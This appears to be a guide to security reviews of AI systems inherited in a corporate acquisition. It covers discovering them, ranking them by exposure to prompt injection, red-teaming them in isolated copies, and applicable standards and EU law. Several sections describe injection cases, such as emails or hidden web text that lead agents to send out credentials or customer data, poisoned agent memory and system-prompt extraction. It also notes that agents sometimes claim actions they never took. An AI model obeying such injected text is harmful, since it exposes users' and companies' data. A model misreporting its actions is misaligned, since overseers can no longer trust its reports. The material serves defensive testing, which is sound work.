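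| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and expense claims | Subscriptions to models, and model charges within a cloud bill | Free accounts, and models on the company's own machines |
| Network traffic | Programs that contact a model supplier | Systems that run rarely, or outside the office network |
| Source code | Model software, stored keys, system prompts and weight files | Tools that staff built on a website without writing code |
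| Token grants | Outside applications with access to mail, files or customer records | Chatbots with no connection to other systems |

A supplier's update can also add a chatbot to ordinary business software, which may not create a new entry in any of these records. The owner has to check the settings of its main business software and ask the people who use it.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many systems have not been found. Suppose the bills reveal 20 AI systems and the source code reveals 15, with 12 appearing in both, for a total of 23 different systems. The code search found 12 of the 20 systems in the bills, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all systems, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25, and about two have not been found. The true number is probably higher, because well-documented systems tend to show up in both searches and obscure ones in neither.

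Each system then needs a named owner who can approve repairs or switch it off. Next, the company should rank the systems for testing, because few companies can test everything at once. Ranking shouldn't delay obvious precautions. If the search finds a forgotten agent that can send payments, someone should disable its payment tool the same day.

### Red-teaming in a copy with synthetic data

Testers should check a model's files before attacking the application around it. If someone has tampered with the files, or they differ from those in production, the test results may apply to the wrong model.

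Testers should red-team a copy of the system. A successful attack on a live agent could refund real money or email real customers, and even a failed one might leave injected text in the agent's memory. The copy keeps the agent's system prompt, model version and tools, but the tools connect to imitation services, such as a mail service that records messages without delivering them. Invented customer records replace the real ones, and each contains a unique string of characters so that testers can recognise a leak even if the agent rewrites the surrounding text.

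The agent in the copy should have the same permissions over the invented records as the live agent has over the real ones. If the builders give the copy narrower access for safety, an attack may fail there but succeed in production. But the test agent's credentials must work only inside the copy. Wiz points out that a shared identity system or connected network can create an attack route between teams, so the copy should be in a separate cloud account.

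Synthetic data won't contain any instructions that an attacker planted in a real help page or saved note before the sale. Investigators therefore have to search the preserved documents and memory separately. They could then load anything suspicious into the copy to see what the agent does.

When testers find flaws, the owner can repair the system or rebuild it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that building a new version and moving the users and data across may be safer than moving a system in an unknown state. Rebuilding may take fairly little work for an agent that relies on a supplier's model, since much of the agent consists of text and settings. But moving the old memory and documents without checking them could bring a planted injection into the new version.

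The retest repeats the attacks that worked and adds variations, in case the repair blocked only the original wording. The buyer connects the acquired systems to its own last, because the connection increases what a hijacked agent could reach. Steenkamp and colleagues recommend putting this order in the contract, with no connection between the networks until the target meets a defined security standard. They also recommend monitoring any privileged account created for the integration and setting an expiry date for it.

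### An illustrative 90-day calendar

The calendar below is a synthesis, and its dates are estimates for a company with perhaps a dozen AI systems. Day 0 is the day the acquisition closes. A stopping rule is the condition that ends or interrupts a stage.

| Days | Stage | Input | Output | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Review records and run permitted tests | Questionnaires, test reports, open vulnerability reports | List of known systems and flaws; plan for closing day | Halt a test if it reaches real customer data or leaves the agreed scope |
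| 0–3 | Preserve, freeze and separate | Administrator access; list of known systems | Forensic copies; separate networks; new credentials for the riskiest connections | Switch to incident response at any sign of an intruder |
| 4–14 | Replace other credentials | List of keys, roles and tokens | New credentials with fewer permissions | Finish when no old credential works |
| 4–21 | Find AI systems | Bills, traffic, code and token grants | Register with an owner for each system | Finish when another search adds nothing new |
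| 22–25 | Rank | Register | Order of testing | Finish when every system has a rank or a shutdown date |
| 26–35 | Check model files and build copies | Weights, provenance records, forensic copies | Checked files; working test copies | Set aside any model with unexplained changes |
| 36–55 | Red-team | Test copies and a list of attackers' goals | Findings that others can reproduce | Finish when the planned attacks are complete; pause if one escapes the copy |
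| 56–75 | Repair or rebuild | Findings | New versions and a record of changes | Switch off any system that staff cannot repair in time |
| 76–85 | Retest | New versions; old and new attacks | Results before and after repair | Return to repair if a serious attack still works |
| 86–90 | Decide on connection | Retest results | Limited connection or a refusal | Do not connect a system that misses the agreed standard |

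Replacing credentials overlaps with searching for systems because each newly found system may have its own tokens. A company with two simple chatbots could finish in much less than 90 days, while one with hundreds of agents might review only the highest-ranked ones in that time. The others should stay disconnected until they are reviewed.

Published guidance supports the general order of the review more than its dates. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends looking for unlisted systems and seeking assurance that no intruder is present before joining networks, but sets no timetable. ICAEW divides a deal into seven phases, only the last of which follows completion. It also refers to the 100-day plan that buyers commonly use for integration, and suggests splitting it into tactical and strategic work so that protection is strongest early on.

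The sources differ mainly in how much testing they place before closing. Bank of America's *The pivotal role of cybersecurity in mergers and acquisitions* includes a possible penetration test in the first stage, during screening and due diligence. Steenkamp and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the deal, with outside scans and a review of past incidents for small purchases, technical tests of high-risk systems where the target holds significant data, and a time-limited search for intruders in the largest or most regulated deals. Testing before closing gives the buyer a chance to change the price or walk away, so it makes sense to ask for it when an AI agent is a large part of what the buyer is paying for. For a minor support chatbot, negotiating permission may take more effort than the test justifies.

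The clawback period may also change the schedule. If the buyer's right to recover money ends on day 60, red-team results that arrive on day 55 leave almost no time to prepare a claim. The owner should then test the most valuable systems first, even if the search for minor ones is still under way.

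## Which inherited systems should be red-teamed first?

A new owner may inherit a dozen AI systems but have time to attack only three or four properly. It should usually start with agents that read text from outsiders, can access private data, and can send information out or take actions. Prompt injection does the most damage in systems with all three traits, and a reviewer can check for them in an afternoon without attacking anything.

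### Three properties that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the best-known name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the model to send them the private data.

Willison lists 17 cases in commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. But when a company has combined tools from several suppliers, no single vendor can close the channel, so a buyer that inherits the combination has to close it.

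Reviewers can also easily overlook the ways data can leave a system. A reviewer who looked only for a tool that sends email would have missed both leaks in Windsurf, and Willison points out that even a link for the user to click can carry data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

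- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person or some other reliable check approves its actions.

The main difference is in the last property. Willison's trifecta describes data theft, while Meta also counts changes to the world, such as a deleted file or a cancelled order. For example, an agent that reads customers' letters and can cancel their insurance policies, but can't send anything out, has all three of Meta's properties without completing Willison's trifecta. An injected letter could make it cancel another customer's policy.

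The diagram in Meta's version originally mislabelled some pairs of properties as "safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without accessing private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits the company's website could publish a scam. Meta's team accepted the objection and relabelled the diagram, describing the rule as a minimum bar against the worst outcomes. Meta also cautions that a user may approve a risky action without reading the warning.

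Meta counts properties within one session, but an injection can outlast the session in an agent's saved notes, as in Windsurf. An agent could read an attacker's instructions on Monday, save them in its notes, and still have them when it opens customer records on Tuesday. For an inherited agent with memory, the reviewer should therefore either treat old notes as untrusted content or count the properties across all sessions that share the notes.

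### What the two tests leave out

Both tests have yes-or-no answers, so several of a company's agents may get the same result. Four other facts help to decide which of those to red-team first.

The account an agent acts through may have wider rights than the agent's tools suggest. A claims tool might show one customer's record at a time but use a database account that can read and delete every record. An attacker who steals the credential gets the account's rights. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) reports finding mostly old mistakes in corporate AI systems, such as tokens with too many permissions, rather than failures peculiar to models. Van Tuyl runs consulting at SpecterOps, which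 sells help with this problem, but the Drift theft fits the description.

Which systems to test first depends partly on whether anyone can undo their actions. Staff can restore a wrongly edited record from a backup and can sometimes recover a payment, but they cannot recall a customer list that has reached a stranger.

The order of testing should depend partly on how many people an attack could affect. An outsider who plants text in a help page may affect everyone who asks about the subject, while a customer who hijacks a support chat often affects only that conversation.

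An inherited system's links to the buyer's network, both existing and planned, are a reason to test it early. OWASP describes a scenario in which attackers use a departed contractor's old access token to plant a backdoor through a connected workspace. The logs contain only generic bot names, so investigators cannot reconstruct what happened. Many people leave in an acquisition, and they probably leave behind many such tokens.

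### OWASP's score for agent vulnerabilities

OWASP has also developed a scoring system for vulnerabilities in agents, called AIVSS. It starts from CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. The reviewer then rates the agent on ten factors that could make the flaw worse, such as how independently the agent acts and whether it can change its own code. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so their sum also runs from 0 to 10. In one published version of the formula,

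AIVSS = ((B + F) / 2) × T

where B is the CVSS score, F is the sum of the factors, and T is an adjustment for how readily attackers can exploit the flaw in practice.

Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and the agent's factors add up to 6. With T set at 1, the result is (9.8 + 6) / 2 = 7.9. The agent's extra abilities should make the flaw more serious, but the result is almost two points lower than the CVSS score. The security firm Spektion describes the CVSS score as a floor, which is inconsistent with averaging. A buyer comparing two AIVSS scores should therefore check that the reviewers used the same formula.

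AIVSS only scores vulnerabilities that somebody has already found, which is the larger problem for a buyer. According to Spektion, it depends on a published entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. An agent the seller built in-house will rarely have one, although a reviewer could estimate a CVSS score by hand. An untested agent may need testing most, but it has no known flaws to score.

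The ten factors are also ordinal, a limit OWASP acknowledges in its guide. Their ratings show order but not the distance between levels. A step from 0 to 0.5 for independence may matter far more than the same step for another factor, but the sum gives them equal weight. AIVSS is therefore more useful after red-teaming, for deciding which findings to repair first, than for choosing which systems to attack.

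### An example: four systems at an insurer

Suppose the buyer has taken over an insurer with four AI systems:

- A public chatbot answers questions from a manual and has no other source.
- A claims assistant reads customers' mail, looks up their records and sends replies without approval.
- A coding agent works in the build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into running software. It reads code and task descriptions written by staff, and it can change and release software.
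- A fraud-scoring model takes numbers from claim forms and returns a score.

The table rates each system from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and all the ratings are invented for illustration. The first row rates who can put text in front of a language model: nobody (0), only staff (1), vetted outsiders such as suppliers (2), or anyone (3). The next six rows rate the harm a hijacked system could do. The priority score is the sum of those six ratings, multiplied by the first row's rating, because prompt injection is impossible if an attacker's text can't reach the system.

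| | Public chatbot | Claims assistant | Coding agent | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to attackers' text | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Private data or sensitive systems | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power to send or act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rights of the account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of undoing actions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Links to the buyer's network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
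| Total harm | 4 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| **Priority score** | **12** | **42** | **16** | **0** |

The claims assistant should clearly be tested first, because it is the only one of the four systems with the whole trifecta. OWASP describes an attack that would suit it, in which an attacker emails an inbox that an agent manages, and the agent finds sensitive information, sends it back in a reply and deletes the original email. Anyone can send hundreds of variations of such an email, so the risk is significant even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

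The coding agent could do the most harm, but it ranks second because only staff write what it reads. Meta gives a similar example, an internal coding agent that can work with little human approval as long as its developers filter everything it reads by author. The buyer may not know whether the insurer has such a filter.

If the coding agent also reads bug reports that anyone can submit through a web form, its exposure rises from 1 to 3 and its score from 16 to 48, which puts it ahead of the claims assistant. If only approved suppliers can submit reports, its exposure is 2 and its score is 32, so it stays in second place. The order therefore depends on who can submit reports, which one of the insurer's engineers could quickly confirm if any of them still work there.

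The higher exposure is realistic. Van Tuyl cites an attack on the coding tool Cline in which indirect injection overlapped with a weakness in the software supply chain. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes another route, which the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high, which made the tool collect credentials and code from the developer's project and send them out by visiting a malicious site.

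The chatbot's low score depends on the claim that it can read only the manual. If its account can also read customer records, its ratings for private data and people affected rise to 3, and its rating for account rights rises to 2. Its score becomes 30, enough for second place in the original ranking. It could leak those records without a tool for sending data, because the person asking the question may be the attacker and would receive the answer directly. In a similar scenario from OWASP, a customer asks a support agent for all known issues with a software release. The agent interprets "issues" broadly, searches an internal engineering database and gives the customer a list of unfixed security flaws.

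The fraud model scores zero because it has no prompt to inject. It could still be dangerous, since someone may have tampered with it before the sale so that certain claims always pass. Specialists can check the model for tampering while others red-team the agents.

The order also depends on the scoring formula. If the reviewer adds exposure to total harm instead of multiplying them, the claims assistant and the coding agent tie at 17, and the fraud model (9) moves ahead of the chatbot (7). Because the ratings are ordinal and some overlap, small differences in score are not meaningful. The reviewer should treat close scores as ties and spend any remaining effort checking the facts behind them. Low-ranked systems should still get a quick automated scan.

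### Which kinds of agent are most exposed?

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, rated coding agents and computer-use agents as the riskiest in the second quarter of 2026. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported the results under the headline claim that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". This wording suggests that AIRQ gave each agent a malicious document and counted how many withstood it.

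The article describes a scoring exercise in which AIRQ rated each agent on its attack surface (the ways an attacker can reach it), its blast radius (the damage a hijacked agent could do) and its defences. The 11% are the agents that combine a large attack surface with strong defences, which places them in the "Fortified Leaders" quadrant of the resulting chart. That figure is not a survival rate, because an agent with a small attack surface would be in a different quadrant however safe it was.

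Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, one of the AIRQ profiles, rates the coding tool in its documented default configuration. Its 18 references are mostly vulnerability records, the vendor's documentation and other people's research, including work by Embrace The Red and HiddenLayer. The profile reports no attack by AIRQ's own reviewers. If AIRQ assessed the other 99 agents the same way, its ratings are based on published material rather than its own attacks.

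Windsurf scored 8.48 out of 10 for attack surface, 8 out of 10 for blast radius and 2 out of 15 for defences. The method is not precise enough to justify two decimal places. Several parts of the attack surface received 5 points out of a possible 4, under what the profile calls an adjusted ceiling. The profile's text also lists four of the six blast-radius factors at the maximum, but the table beside it shows only three.

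Coding agents are plausibly among the most exposed, since they read a lot of outside material and need broad access to be useful. But AIRQ's method would exaggerate any difference in exposure, because researchers look for flaws in popular coding tools and publish them, which raises those tools' scores. An agent that an insurer built for itself has no public record, and could look safer only because nobody has examined it. The seller may also have changed the default settings, for better or worse.

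AIRQ gives a buyer good reason to look at coding agents early, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed. Its method is worth copying. Adversa AI established from documents alone that Windsurf had the whole trifecta, and a buyer can check each inherited agent the same way before the red team starts.

### Can internal tools wait?

Tools that only employees can use may still need early testing, even though an outsider cannot send them a message. The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 used one of its internal AI tools during the theft. As far as public accounts show, Binance had not inherited that tool in an acquisition.

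Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes the attack based on Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were.

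In September, the attackers approached Engineer B, who was looking for a new job, through a recruitment site. After interviews with a fictitious company, Engineer B downloaded a coding assignment containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer. Engineer A's computer held a token that let anyone who held it deploy new software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

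The first transfers took four minutes. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal also called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

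Segal is right that the tool deserves attention, but Binance hasn't explained how the attackers misused it. They may have injected instructions, exploited an ordinary software flaw, or simply asked the tool to do things that Engineer B was allowed to ask for. In the last case, the tool could have passed every prompt-injection test and still given them access to the other two computers. A review of its permissions would have been more likely to reveal the danger. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

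The theft is good evidence that someone should check early what internal tools can access, though only weak evidence that those tools need early injection tests. Limiting a tool to staff is a poor reason to postpone the access check, because an attacker who controls one employee's computer can use the tool too.

An acquisition may make that first step easier. Employees who fear for their jobs look for new ones, so a fake recruiter would probably find more willing candidates after a deal is announced. Segal points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the job search. Segal suggests promising in advance that nobody will be punished for reporting. A new owner could do this on the first day with little effort.

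The simplest way to include this threat in the ranking is to score every system twice, once for an outsider and once for an attacker who already controls an ordinary employee's account. In the insurer example, the claims assistant ranks first for an outsider, by 42 to 16. An attacker with an employee's account can write the code and task descriptions that the coding agent reads, which raises the agent's exposure to 3 and puts it first, by 48 to 42. The buyer should red-team both systems before the other two, starting with the claims assistant because attacking it takes only an email.

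Until the coding agent is red-teamed, the buyer can reduce its account's permissions. Replacing the credentials alone would not be enough. Binance replaced Engineer A's credentials in June, but by October the engineer's computer held a token with enough access to help the attackers reach the wallets.

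## Which tests do published standards and AI law ask for?

There is no accepted list of attacks that an inherited AI system must withstand. The main AI security standards don't deal specifically with acquisitions, and most describe risks without setting a pass mark. The European Union's AI Act will require some systems to resist attack, but largely leaves the choice of tests to the company responsible. The buyer therefore has to compile its own list of tests from general documents and decide what counts as passing.

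Besides OWASP and NIST, the main publishers are MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, and ETSI, a European standards body. Their documents are voluntary, although a contract can require any of them.

| Document | Lists risks? | Prescribes tests? | Sets pass marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (August 2026) | Yes, ranked | No | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) | Yes | No | No |
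| OWASP AI Testing Guide 1.0 (November 2025) | Yes | Yes, 32 tests | No overall mark |
| OWASP AI verification standard 1.0 | Only through its requirements | Yes, 191 requirements to check | Pass or fail on each requirement |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks (2025) | Yes, by type of attack | No | No |
| NIST work on agent security | Yes | Experiments, but no required tests | No |
| MITRE ATLAS (updated continually) | Yes, as attackers' techniques | No | No |
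| ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Briefly | Requires testing without giving procedures | No |

### How much does OWASP's ranking mean?

OWASP's announcement (2026) says the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications is the first to check the experts' vote against a large body of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains the method. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

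Experts voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have ranked outside the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard against injection that few clean cases reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but another is probably that public databases mostly record flaws in products that many companies use, and would rarely include a support agent that a seller built for itself. The incident count is therefore weak evidence about the systems a buyer is most likely to inherit.

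Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Both the vote and the incidents supported that change, which is another reason to check permissions early. Tampered models fall under two entries, supply chain (fourth) and data and model poisoning (fifth).

OWASP's first list covers a model as one component of an application, while its list for agents covers a model that uses tools, keeps memory and triggers actions in other systems. For the insurer with four AI systems, the public chatbot mainly needs the first list, and the claims assistant and coding agent need both. NIST's taxonomy is a better starting point for the fraud model, which isn't a language model, because the taxonomy also covers attacks on predictive models.

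### Documents that contain actual tests

OWASP's AI Testing Guide comes closest to a ready-made test plan. Its 32 tests cover the application (14), the model (seven), the infrastructure (six) and the data (five). It has separate tests for direct and indirect injection, limits on an agent's behaviour, supply-chain tampering and poisoned fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). Others cover bias, hallucination and whether users rely on the system too much. A buyer with only a few weeks can postpone most of these last tests, unless a wrong answer would cause serious harm. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

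OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is better suited to a contract, because an auditor can check each requirement separately. It is unrelated to the similarly named AIVSS, OWASP's severity score. Its 191 requirements are divided into three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for most systems in production, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. A buyer could require the seller to meet Level 2 before closing, or use the same level to decide when an inherited agent is ready to be connected.

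A company can meet a requirement and still have a serious weakness. One requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company that replaces its tokens every five years could meet that wording, but a stolen token could remain usable for years. The buyer should therefore add its own limits, such as a maximum token age of 30 days. It also needs a separate limit on successful injections, since a system with every required control may still follow instructions in a malicious email.

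OWASP also publishes a manual for red teams. According to OWASP's *Resources Library*, the manual's eight phases include planning, mapping entry points, exploitation and persistence, and a separate guide covers how to choose an outside testing firm.

### NIST and MITRE: a shared vocabulary for attacks

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur. A buyer can use it to find gaps in a seller's report, which may include hundreds of direct injections but no attacks by a third party who can edit a document the system reads. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many successful attacks are acceptable.

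NIST's work on agents is more experimental. In January 2025 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published experiments on agent hijacking that used the AgentDojo simulations. A year later the centre asked the public for information on securing agents. Both are useful groundwork for a standard, but a seller cannot be "NIST certified" against prompt injection based on either.

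MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies. It is particularly useful for planning a red-team exercise because it covers whole attacks, from gathering information to stealing data, including the steps before and after a prompt injection. However, a seller that claims to have "covered ATLAS" may have tried each technique once or a thousand times, or may only have made a spreadsheet that matches techniques to defences.

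### ETSI's rule about a change of owner

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains 13 principles. Any company that claims to follow the standard must meet its "shall" provisions, while its "should" provisions are recommendations.

Several of ETSI's mandatory provisions suit an acquisition. Companies must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a new owner couldn't rely only on the developer's old results. The operator must test a system before deployment, with the developer's support. Developers must release fingerprints of the model components they share so others can check the files. ETSI recommends but does not require independent security testers, an audit log of changes to system prompts, and new security tests after major updates.

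Only one provision, from ETSI, deals directly with a change of owner. A company that transfers ownership of a model or its training data must involve the people responsible for the data and "securely dispose of these assets." The stated purpose is to stop security problems from passing from one system to another. A buyer doesn't want the seller to destroy the model it has just paid for, so a sensible reading is that the seller should delete its remaining copies after the handover. In an acquisition, it should do so only after the buyer has made forensic copies. The duty falls on the party that gives up the model, so the provision doesn't specify what a new owner should test.

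*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard's entry in the catalogue of the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. ETSI promotes the standard as support for the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but following it doesn't prove compliance with the Act. The companion document on how to check whether a company meets the standard was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A seller that claimed to follow the standard around that time may only have assessed itself.

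### From risk to test to evidence

Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology* describes what the security auditing company Hacken records during a test. Testers should verify an action by its actual effect, such as a message in the imitation mail service, rather than rely on an agent's statement that it has sent a file, because language models sometimes describe actions they never took. They should also record the versions, the settings and the number of runs, and repeat the task without the attack for comparison.

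The table below is a synthesis of OWASP's tests and Ajayi's advice on evidence, adapted to inherited systems.

| Risk | Test | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Type attacks from an ordinary user's account | Transcripts, versions, attempts and successes |
| Indirect injection | Plant attacks in emails, files or pages that the system reads | Planted text, resulting tool calls and their actual effects |
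| Data leak | Put unique strings in invented records and look for them in replies, links and web requests | Outgoing traffic that contains the strings |
| Excessive agency | Try to make the agent act beyond the user's rights | Log showing whether the tool allowed or blocked the action |
| Poisoned memory | Plant a note in one session and start another | Memory before and after, and later behaviour |
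| Hidden context exposure | Try to extract the system prompt and tool descriptions | Extracted text compared with the original, and any secrets in it |
| Tampered model files | Compare fingerprints with the publisher's | Both fingerprints and the source of each file |
| Poisoned training or backdoor | Trace the training data and search for triggers | Provenance records, and results with and without suspected triggers |
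| Evasion of a predictive model | Make small changes to inputs, such as a claim form | Original and changed inputs with their scores |

A buyer doesn't need to run the tests in every row on every system. The public chatbot, for example, has no memory or tools, so its first tests are for direct injection and hidden context exposure. It also needs testing for poisoned documents if anyone outside the company can edit the manual.

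### What does a seller's certificate show?

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends obtaining a provider's audit report or certificate and reviewing it for gaps. A buyer should check which systems it covers, when the auditor did the work, and whether anyone tested the system by attacking it. Even an independent assessment may not include such a test, because the Alliance's guidelines for application providers call for adversarial testing in these assessments only "where applicable".

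ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can certify a company under it without trying any prompt injections. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, and the stated scope may leave out the product the buyer wants. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the seller keeps records and has made someone responsible for each risk, which should make the buyer's review easier.

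SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Jannawar's *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* found that SOC 2 and the information-security standard ISO 27001 don't cover prompt injection. A company can add its own controls against injection for the auditor to check, but a buyer shouldn't assume it has. A SOC 2 report may also exclude the supplier that hosts the model. It is more useful for questions about access tokens and staff accounts, which were the weak point in the Drift theft.

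AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for them. It requires regular adversarial testing by outsiders, including for prompt injection, so it gives the best evidence of the three that testers have attacked the agent. The buyer still needs the test report, because a certificate alone doesn't show how hard the testers tried or which tools the agent had at the time. OWASP has published a mapping between AIUC-1 and its own list of agent risks, which can show the buyer what the tests should have covered.

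Any of these documents can go out of date quickly. An agent might pass its tests in March, move to a new model in June and gain the ability to issue refunds in July. Its certificate would still be valid in August, although nobody had tested the new model with the ability to issue refunds. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change, and has published a method for continuous assessment. A buyer that moves the agent into its own company after closing should also ask the certifier whether the certificate still applies.

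### When does the buyer become the "provider"?

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, broadly the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. High-risk systems include those that screen job applications or set prices for life and health insurance, but usually not ordinary support chatbots.

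If the buyer purchases a company's shares, the acquired company normally continues to exist and keeps its role as provider or deployer. If the buyer purchases only the AI product and goes on selling it, the buyer will probably become the provider. In addition, Article 25 makes any company the provider if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
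- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk.

All of these could happen during an ordinary integration. The buyer might put its own logo on an acquired tool that screens CVs. It might also let the insurer's claims assistant help set health-insurance premiums, which would make the assistant high-risk when it probably wasn't before.

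A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the system's original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A small security repair probably doesn't qualify, but replacing the model might. After a substantial modification, the previous provider must supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller that has closed down or lost its engineers may be unable to help, so the buyer should collect the technical documents at closing.

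### What does Article 15 require, and from when?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. A prompt injection, such as an email that makes an agent follow an attacker's orders, plainly alters the system's use or outputs, though the article doesn't name this kind of attack.

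Article 15 doesn't list the attacks to test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market or into use, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose, so a company needs a pass mark and a reason for it. The law doesn't specify whether one successful injection in 1,000 attempts is acceptable.

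These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before their date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities have separate rules. A buyer that plans to rebuild an inherited high-risk system should therefore check the date before scheduling the work, but should not leave a known flaw open just because the legal deadline is later.

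The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the protections work. This requirement is in Article 32, under which the British regulator fined Marriott. It applies to an inherited chatbot that handles personal data, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk. Article 32 doesn't prescribe prompt-injection tests, but a company that had never tried one on an agent with access to customer records would struggle to show that its testing was adequate.

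## How is an inherited system tested for prompt injection?

Testers list every place where outside text enters the system and every way the system can send something out. Then they try to make text from an attacker cause something harmful to leave. They work in the isolated copy with invented customers, so a successful attack harms nobody. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the ways in and the ways out.
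2. Choose what an attacker would want, and decide how a program will recognise success.
3. Run ordinary tasks without any attack.
4. Run a fixed set of known attacks.
5. Revise the attacks that failed and try them again.
6. For each success, find out whether the model, a tool or the monitoring failed.
7. Record the finding, repair the system and repeat the tests.

### Ways in and ways out

The seller's documents may not list everything the model reads. Before writing any attacks, testers can find the open channels more reliably by putting a different harmless code word in each possible channel, running some ordinary tasks, and checking which code words appear in the text sent to the model. If the code word in a file name appears, an attacker could use file names to get text to the model.

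| Channel | Who can write there | What testers may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone who can open it | Links that open the chat with a message already filled in |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Subject lines, quoted replies and calendar invitations |
| Documents | Customers, suppliers and staff | Comments and text in the same colour as the page |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Text that a browser doesn't display |
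| Support tickets | Customers | Form fields that staff never read |
| File names | Whoever uploads the file | Names inside a compressed folder |
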